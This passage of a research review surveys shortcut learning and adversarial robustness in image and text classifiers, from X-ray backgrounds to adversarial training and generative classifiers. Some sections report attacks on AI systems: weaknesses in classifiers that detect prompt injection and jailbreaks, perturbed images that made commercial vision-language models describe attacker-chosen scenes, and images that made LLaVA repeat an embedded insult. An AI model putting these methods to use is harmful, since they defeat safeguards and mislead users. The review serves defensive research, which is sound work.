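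The background may have predicted the answer because patterns recorded under the same conditions often came from similar samples, although this is a guess. It would also explain why simulated patterns helped. Yue, Mehdi and colleagues had earlier simulated patterns for the same alloy by calculating how its crystals scatter X-rays (*Exploring 2D X-Ray Diffraction Phase Fraction Analysis with Convolutional Neural Networks*). These patterns have no background from a particular day's measurements, so a network trained on them has to learn the reflections.

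Another way to expose this problem is to train a network to predict a label that the image cannot plausibly reveal. InDepthNH's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't* reports on a Dartmouth Health study in which Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The networks achieved an AUROC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

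The networks probably predicted what patients drink by combining traces of the clinic, the equipment and the patient's sex or race, all of which can be correlated with diet, rather than from anything in the knee itself. A network could reach a similar score on a real medical question in the same way, and researchers would have no reason to suspect it from the score alone.

### Sentences that reveal their own labels

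Text datasets can contain equally revealing clues. In natural language inference, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. To build one large dataset, researchers showed paid workers a picture caption and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

The workers often made a sentence false by adding a word such as "nobody" or "no". For a sentence that might be true, they often added a purpose or another detail that the caption did not mention. These habits are called annotation artifacts because they come from how people produced the data.

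In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) hid the caption and trained a simple classifier on the second sentence alone. The task is meant to require both sentences, but the classifier was right 67% of the time, compared with about 34% for always giving the most common answer. Three standard networks that received both sentences were roughly 15 percentage points less accurate on the examples the simple classifier got wrong, which suggests that they used the same artifacts.

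In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen used new sentences to test a different shortcut. Networks had learned that one sentence usually follows from another if it uses the same words, so they tended to classify "The doctor paid the actor" as following from "The doctor was paid by the actor". Most of the networks scored far below chance on sentences like these, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

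### Leaving out whole datasets

Some newer text classifiers protect AI systems from malicious prompts. Such prompts include jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safety rules, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in emails or other material that the model processes. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts and trained linear classifiers on the internal activations of language models.

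Some of the datasets contain only malicious prompts, and others only harmless ones. One of the harmless datasets consists of emails from the company Enron, so a classifier can learn that anything formatted like an office email is harmless. The COVID-19 collections had the same flaw.

A random split puts prompts from every dataset in both the training and the test data. With this split, the classifier's AUROC was 0.996 for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Fomin then left out one dataset at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the missing one. The AUROC over all these tests was 0.912. For three other language models, the AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

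Leaving a dataset out of training lowered the classifier's accuracy on it by widely varying amounts. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset and from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. Performance also depended on the language model. On a set of attacks hidden in the outputs of software tools, a classifier based on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9%, and one based on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

A separate classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, so the possible shortcut was highly detectable. To find features that depended on it, Fomin described the activations as a combination of features from a sparse autoencoder and compared each feature's weight before and after leaving out a dataset:

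retention = smallest value of (weight without the dataset)/(weight with all datasets)

A retention near 1 means that the feature matters about equally whichever datasets are present. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when a particular dataset was missing. Fomin classified 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights as shortcuts because their retention was below 0.5. The count depends heavily on this cut-off, with seven features below 0.3 and 28 below 0.7.

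Removing the 14 features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, so Fomin doesn't claim that they caused the gap. Other features may have replaced them, just as a model with thousands of weak features can work without any few of them. Fomin also removed the directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Average accuracy on unseen datasets then fell slightly, probably because some of those directions also help to recognise attacks.

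Shortcuts may not explain the whole gap. A dataset left out of training may contain a new kind of attack, which would be harder to detect even for a classifier without shortcuts. Combining the tests may also exaggerate the drop. A separate classifier is trained for each left-out dataset, and a score of 0.6 from one may not mean the same as 0.6 from another, which would lower an AUROC calculated on all the scores together. The test does show that a score of 0.996 on a random split is a poor guide to performance on prompts from a new source.

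### How common shortcuts are, and whether they harm patients

These audits show that particular classifiers rely on the wrong evidence. They can't show what share of classifiers do this, because researchers tend to audit systems they already suspect, and audits that find a problem are probably more likely to be published. Zech, Badgeley, DeGrave, Bender and their colleagues trained the networks they examined, and of the medical classifiers described here, only the melanoma classifier was a commercial product.

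Reviews cover more studies but examine each one less closely. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) assessed 62 papers on detecting COVID-19 or predicting its course from X-rays and CT scans, and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. They cited many flaws besides shortcuts, such as small samples and a lack of external testing.

*A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* covers 467 studies. Many identified bias by comparing a model's performance between groups of patients. When researchers tried to explain a bias, its cause usually remained unclear. An unexplained difference in performance could come from a shortcut, too few examples of one group, or real differences in how the disease appears.

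There is even less evidence on whether these errors harm patients, and none of these audits followed patients to find out. A false alarm caused by a pen mark could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, and a network that relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs could miss an untreated one. Whether this happens depends on how much the doctor trusts the network and what other tests the patient has.

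To measure harm, a hospital would have to record the network's answer, the doctor's decision and the patient's outcome, along with details such as which scanner was used. It would have to keep recording them after the network passed its first checks, because a network that relies on patterns specific to one hospital may make few errors there until the hospital replaces a scanner or changes which patients it sends to which machine.

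## Tests of whether scale or retraining removes the errors

Attempts to fix these errors also test explanations of what causes them. If networks are fragile because they were trained on too few images, training on more should make them harder to attack. If they use a background because it usually matches the label, retraining them on images where it doesn't should make them stop. An explanation is incomplete if the errors remain after the cause it proposes is removed.

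### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average loss after an attacker has done the worst it can to each image:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so the computer approximates it by attacking each batch of images, typically with ten gradient steps. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that such a training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

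The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks the resulting networks. Its main ranking tests them on CIFAR-10 images altered by AutoAttack within an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. In April 2026 the top network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, classified 73.71% of the attacked images correctly. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a slightly higher figure for a network that is not on the leaderboard.

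| Network | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Adversarial training therefore removes most of the vulnerability on these small images, but the leading entry still loses 20 percentage points to the attack.

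Better attacks can only lower figures like these. One entry, MeanSparse, had 75.28% accuracy against AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its design reduced that to 73.10%. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20%, and a third from 18.50% to 7.40%. RobustBench therefore records the lowest accuracy found under any attack alongside the standard score.

In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026), Wang replaced the last layer of Bartoldson and colleagues' network with one that compares an image's features with typical features of each class. Accuracy under attack rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, and ordinary accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. Wang acknowledges that the new layer hides the gradients that attackers follow, and designed attacks to get around this. The gain is provisional until other people have tried to break the defence.

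### The cost in ordinary accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. On unaltered images, the robust networks were on average 12.0 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary network and 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or similar design. The ten most robust were 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary network.

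Tsipras and colleagues' model predicts this kind of drop in accuracy when the robust features are less accurate than the fragile ones. But on CIFAR-10, much of the drop seems to come from a shortage of data. When Wu and colleagues adversarially trained a vision transformer on the real training images alone, it scored 77.2% on unaltered images and 56.9% under a 40-step attack. When 90% of the training images came from an image generator, it scored 94.4% and 73.8%. Both kinds of accuracy rose by about 17 points, so raising one does not always lower the other.

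Their training method also has a setting for how much weight to give robustness relative to ordinary accuracy. Raising it from 3 to 6 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 94.35% to 93.07% and accuracy under attack from 71.31% to 70.69%. Low ordinary accuracy in a robust network therefore does not necessarily mean that the network gained robustness in exchange.

Accuracy and robustness may still conflict somewhat. The best ordinary network scores 99.5%, almost four points above Wu and colleagues' best, and no robust network has matched it.

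### A predicted ceiling near 90%

In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether much larger networks and datasets would solve the problem. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, using generators of seven different qualities. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training images. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and dataset. The quality of the generated images affects both B and E.

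The fitted formula predicts that accuracy under attack rises slowly and levels off near 90%, even with unlimited images as good as real ones. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, up to a billion times as many as the study used for its best network. The study estimates that this would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

They also showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimate that people would agree with the original label on only about 90% of all attacked images, because the attack had changed what the other 10% seem to show. In one image labeled "horse", people no longer saw a horse.

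The true class of these altered images has changed, so they are not adversarial examples in the strict sense. If the estimate is right, they make up well over a third of the network's remaining errors, and robust networks look worse on the leaderboard than they are.

The human result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are much farther apart than the attack's limit, because that distance is between real photographs. An attacked image of a horse doesn't have to match a real photograph of a deer for people to misread it, especially at 32 × 32 pixels, where a few changed pixels can blur a leg or an ear.

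The prediction of 90% is much less certain than the human result. Bartoldson and colleagues derived it from networks that were right at most about three-quarters of the time, and extrapolated the curve across many orders of magnitude. Progress since then has been slow, as they expected. Their network still led the leaderboard two years later. Wu and colleagues' transformer was only about 1.3 points better, even after Wu's team raised their own starting result by 3.7 points with a larger network and five times as many passes through the data. Nobody has come close enough to 90% to test whether the ceiling exists.

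### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

A network might also be fragile because it is too small. A model with about n parameters can usually fit n training labels, but Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that fitting them smoothly requires about n·d parameters, where d is the input dimension.

"Smoothly" refers to the Lipschitz constant, the most that the output can change per unit of ℓ2 distance. The theorem assumes that some of the variation in the labels is random, so no rule could predict it from the inputs. A model whose training error is below this noise level must have memorised some of the noise. If it has p parameters, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

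√(nd/p)

ignoring logarithms and constant factors. For CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, a model with p = n has a Lipschitz constant of order 55. With p = nd, the limit falls to about 1.

The proof uses concentration of measure. In high dimension, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L gives nearly the same output on almost all inputs, so it is unlikely to match a random label. The probability that it matches all n labels is about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so p has to be at least about nd/L² for one of them to fit the data.

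CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the law's estimate is

50,000 × 3,072 = 153,600,000 parameters

Many ordinary networks are smaller than this, but Bartoldson and colleagues' best network is more than twice as large, and an attacker can still fool it on many images. The law gives a size below which smooth memorisation is impossible, but exceeding that size doesn't make a network robust. A model can reach the limit by storing every training image and responding only to inputs close to one of them, but it would be useless on new images.

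The number of parameters needed also depends on how dimensions are counted. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixel values. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with this smaller effective dimension in place of d, and they prove it for data on some curved surfaces. If CIFAR-10 had an effective dimension of 40, the estimate would fall from 154 million parameters to 2 million, a number that almost any modern network exceeds.

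This uncertainty affects their suggestion that robust ImageNet networks may not exist yet because nobody has trained one large enough. They assume an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values, and estimate that such a network would need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. But they also cite a measured effective dimension of about 40 for ImageNet. With 14 million images, that gives only 560 million parameters, which is within the range they report for robustly trained networks in 2021. They warn that such measurements may not be appropriate for the law, because data packed into a small region behave as if they had more dimensions.

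*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the theorem by removing the assumption that the data show concentration of measure. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (November 2026) restates the original law with explicit constants, which are large. For 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the restated theorem applies only if the training error is at least 0.69 below the noise level, on a scale where completely random two-class labels have a noise level of 1. That would require at least 22% of the labels to be wrong. The figure of 154 million for CIFAR-10 is therefore a rough guide based on how the law scales, not a proven threshold.

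Training on 300 million generated images helped the leading CIFAR-10 network, although the law also seems to imply that more data should make robustness harder to achieve. For that many images, n·d is about 920 billion, thousands of times the network's size. The likely reason the images helped is that the law applies only to networks that have memorised the noise in their training data, and a network can't memorise the noise in so many images. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the law doesn't apply if training stops at the noise level. Nakkiran's experiment with black and white images fits this account, since the network became fragile only by memorising wrong labels.

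### Billions of training images

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 existing image networks whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They tested the networks on images with geometric patterns laid over them, added objects, or blur and other corruption, and on drawings or paintings in place of photographs. These changes were visible and were made without using gradients, so the study is closer to a test of distribution shift than of adversarial perturbations.

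The failure rate, meaning how often a change to the input turned a correct answer into a wrong one, fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data. The fitted line goes from 36% at 1.2 million images to 23% at 22 billion, so multiplying the data by 18,000 removed only about a third of the failures. The rate fell by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters. The larger networks also tended to have more training data, so these figures don't separate the effect of network size from the effect of data.

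The choice of images mattered more than their number. The network with the lowest failure rate, 10.3%, was a version of DINOv2, which learns without labels from a carefully selected collection of images. Networks trained on about 155 times as many images, taken from the web, did almost as well. Six people who classified pictures from ten classes with the patterns laid over them scored above 93%, even when the patterns were strongest.

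### Commercial vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, are far larger than the CIFAR-10 networks and learn from far more varied data. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026), Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested three commercial ones. They made perturbations on other models that they could inspect, then tried them on these three. An attack succeeded if the model described a scene they had chosen instead of the one in the picture.

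With an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, and without sending the commercial model a single query beforehand, they succeeded on 93% of 100 images for GPT-5, 81% for Gemini-3.5-Flash and 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The next table gives the results when they could also query the model while preparing the attack:

| Largest change to any value | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
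| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% or less |
| 16/255 | 97% | 85% | 70% |

The largest of these limits is about nine times the change to the panda and twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The test for success was also lenient, requiring a score of only 0.3 out of 1 from a language model that rated how similar the description was to one of the target scene. Human judges mostly agreed with the verdicts at that threshold, but raising it to 0.7 lowers the success rates at 16/255 from 97%, 85% and 70% to 45%, 40% and 11%.

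Scale has therefore not removed the problem, although these models resist the smallest perturbations fairly well when the attacker can't see inside them. An attacker who could compute their gradients would probably do better at every perturbation size. The low rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are also weak evidence of robustness, because an older attack that fooled GPT-5 on 96% of the images fooled the Claude model on only 9%, and the newer one raised that to 64% without any queries.

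Letting a model reason longer before it answers helps little by itself. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attack succeeded on 60% of images when Claude Sonnet 4.6 used extended thinking. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier test in which the maximum amount of reasoning lowered the success rate of ready-made attacks on OpenAI's o1 only from 46% to 39%.

McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning can't help a model that has already misperceived the picture. They compared three versions of the open model LLaVA. On four tasks under attack, the version with no adversarial training averaged 1.0, the lightly trained version 20.1 and the extensively trained version 61.5. They then told each model to ignore any text in an image, while an attacker altered the image to make the model repeat an insult written in it. For the extensively trained version, the instruction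 raised the attacker's loss from 12.4 to 21.1, making the insult much less likely. The instruction made almost no difference to the lightly trained version and didn't protect the version without adversarial training.

In another of their tests, an attacker tried to make the models call a football a cube. The perturbation that fooled ordinary LLaVA looked like noise and left the ball round, while the one that fooled the extensively trained version gave the ball visible edges and corners. The attacks that still work on a robust model partly change what the picture shows, as with Bartoldson and colleagues' images.

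### Reweighting and retraining the last layer

For shortcuts, the most direct remedy is to break the link between the feature and the label. Group reweighting does this by giving each group the same total weight in the loss, however few examples it has:

loss = average over groups of (average loss within the group)

In Waterbirds, each of the 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land then counts about 21 times as much as an average picture. With these weights, the background no longer predicts the kind of bird.

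Reweighting is less effective in networks large enough to fit every training picture, as Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 did. Once the loss is near zero in every group, multiplying it by 21 changes very little. Reweighting therefore works better with something that prevents memorisation, such as a penalty on large network weights or a shorter training run.

Last-layer retraining tests whether the errors come from how a network weights its features rather than from which features it has learned. It keeps the trained network's features fixed and refits only the final layer, a linear classifier, on a small set of images in which the groups are balanced. Any improvement therefore has to come from features the network had already learned. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed the method in 2022 and found that it could match much more complex remedies. The networks had often learned to recognise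 the bird, but the last layer gave too much weight to the background.

Both methods need somebody to label the groups. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested training without these labels, when only the classes can be balanced. On Waterbirds, balancing the classes barely changed worst-group accuracy (32.2% with ordinary training, 31.6% with balanced classes), because most waterbirds were still on water. On CelebA, a set of portraits where the task is to recognise blond hair and very few of the blond people are men, balancing the classes raised worst-group accuracy from 50.5% to 68.9%.

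Two other methods treat the training examples that a first network gets wrong as probably being the exceptions. Neither improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by as much as one point, and both made a classifier of tissue samples worse on images from a new hospital. Li and colleagues chose all settings by average accuracy, as a developer who doesn't know about the shortcut would have to. The methods may do better when a developer can tune them on the worst group.

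The networks in this comparison also started from random weights. Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50, which was pretrained on ImageNet, reached 60.0% accuracy on the worst group with ordinary training. A network trained from scratch on only a few thousand bird images may never have learned the feature that reweighting is supposed to emphasize.

### Classifiers that model the whole picture

Li and colleagues' own remedy changes what the network learns to do. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given the input. A generative classifier learns the probability of the input given each label, and then chooses the label y with the largest

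p(x | y) · p(y)

The image classifier uses a diffusion model trained to remove noise from pictures of a stated class. It adds noise to a picture, removes the noise once for each possible class, and chooses the class with the smallest error. The text classifier uses a language model trained to start from a marker for the class, and chooses the class that makes the text most probable.

Generative training should produce fewer shortcuts because it should avoid the stall in the XOR proof. A generative model has to account for every part of the picture, and modeling water well doesn't help it draw a beak, so it keeps learning about both.

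A generative classifier must still weight each feature. In the simplest kind, which treats features as independent, a feature's weight is the difference between its class averages divided by its variance within a class. Suppose a background feature is +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time. Its class averages are 0.9 and −0.9, and its variance within each class is 0.19. A bird feature with the same averages but a variance of 0.05 gets almost four times the weight. This rule favours features that are consistent within a class, as core features like the bird's usually are.

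Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of classifier on five datasets. "Hard cases" are the worst group or images from a new source, depending on the dataset:

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier, usual test | Generative, usual test | Ordinary classifier, hard cases | Generative, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
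| Camelyon17 (tissue, new hospital) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did better on the hard cases in all five datasets, even though they had no information about the groups. Both kinds of classifier were trained on the same data, so this supports the claim that shortcuts come partly from the training objective and not only from the data.

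But the paper's title overstates the results. On Waterbirds, the generative classifier is 17 points worse on the worst group than on average, so it probably still uses the background to some extent. On CelebA, it is only half a point better on the worst group than balancing the classes, and on CivilComments it loses almost 11 points of ordinary accuracy. It is also slow, because it evaluates every class separately. A task with 1,000 classes would need at least 1,000 passes through the network for each picture, and the image version repeats each pass with several samples of noise.

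### Whether one remedy helps with the other failure

If both failures had the same cause, a remedy for one should reduce the other. The evidence from adversarial training is mostly against this. Li and colleagues cite two 2020 studies that found that robustness to adversarial perturbations did not carry over to distribution shift. In Yin and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, adversarial training helped with pixel noise but made performance worse in simulated fog.

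Training on one kind of change can protect a network against only some variations of it. When Zimmerli and colleagues trained networks on pictures overlaid with geometric patterns, the networks became robust to new pattern shapes but not to new colours.

Adversarial training could strengthen a shortcut. A metal token on an X-ray or a lake behind a bird is a robust feature, because an attacker who may change each pixel by only 8/255 can't remove it. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, suppose the background is the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time, and fine details of the bird are the 10,000 weak features. A classifier that averages the weak features is right on 99.87% of the birds with a misleading background. It fails under attack, so adversarial training would produce a classifier that relies on the background instead and is wrong on every one of those birds. This calculation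 uses a simple model, but it suggests that anyone who trains a medical classifier adversarially should recheck its accuracy on its worst group afterwards.

There is less evidence on whether removing shortcuts makes networks harder to attack. Shah and colleagues' joined images suggest that it might, because a network that relied on the digit alone had a smaller margin than one that also used the vehicle. But the network in the cluster proofs was fragile even though the groups were already balanced. Ordinary networks also get every attacked CIFAR-10 image wrong, although the dataset has equal numbers of images in each class and no single known shortcut as strong as the background in Waterbirds.

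Generative classifiers are the best candidate for a remedy that helps with both, and Li and colleagues cite several studies in which such classifiers also resisted adversarial attacks better. Those results need the same scrutiny as the defences on the leaderboard. A classifier that adds random noise and runs many times per picture is hard to attack with ordinary gradient methods, so attacks may rarely succeed only because nobody has yet adapted them to this kind of classifier.
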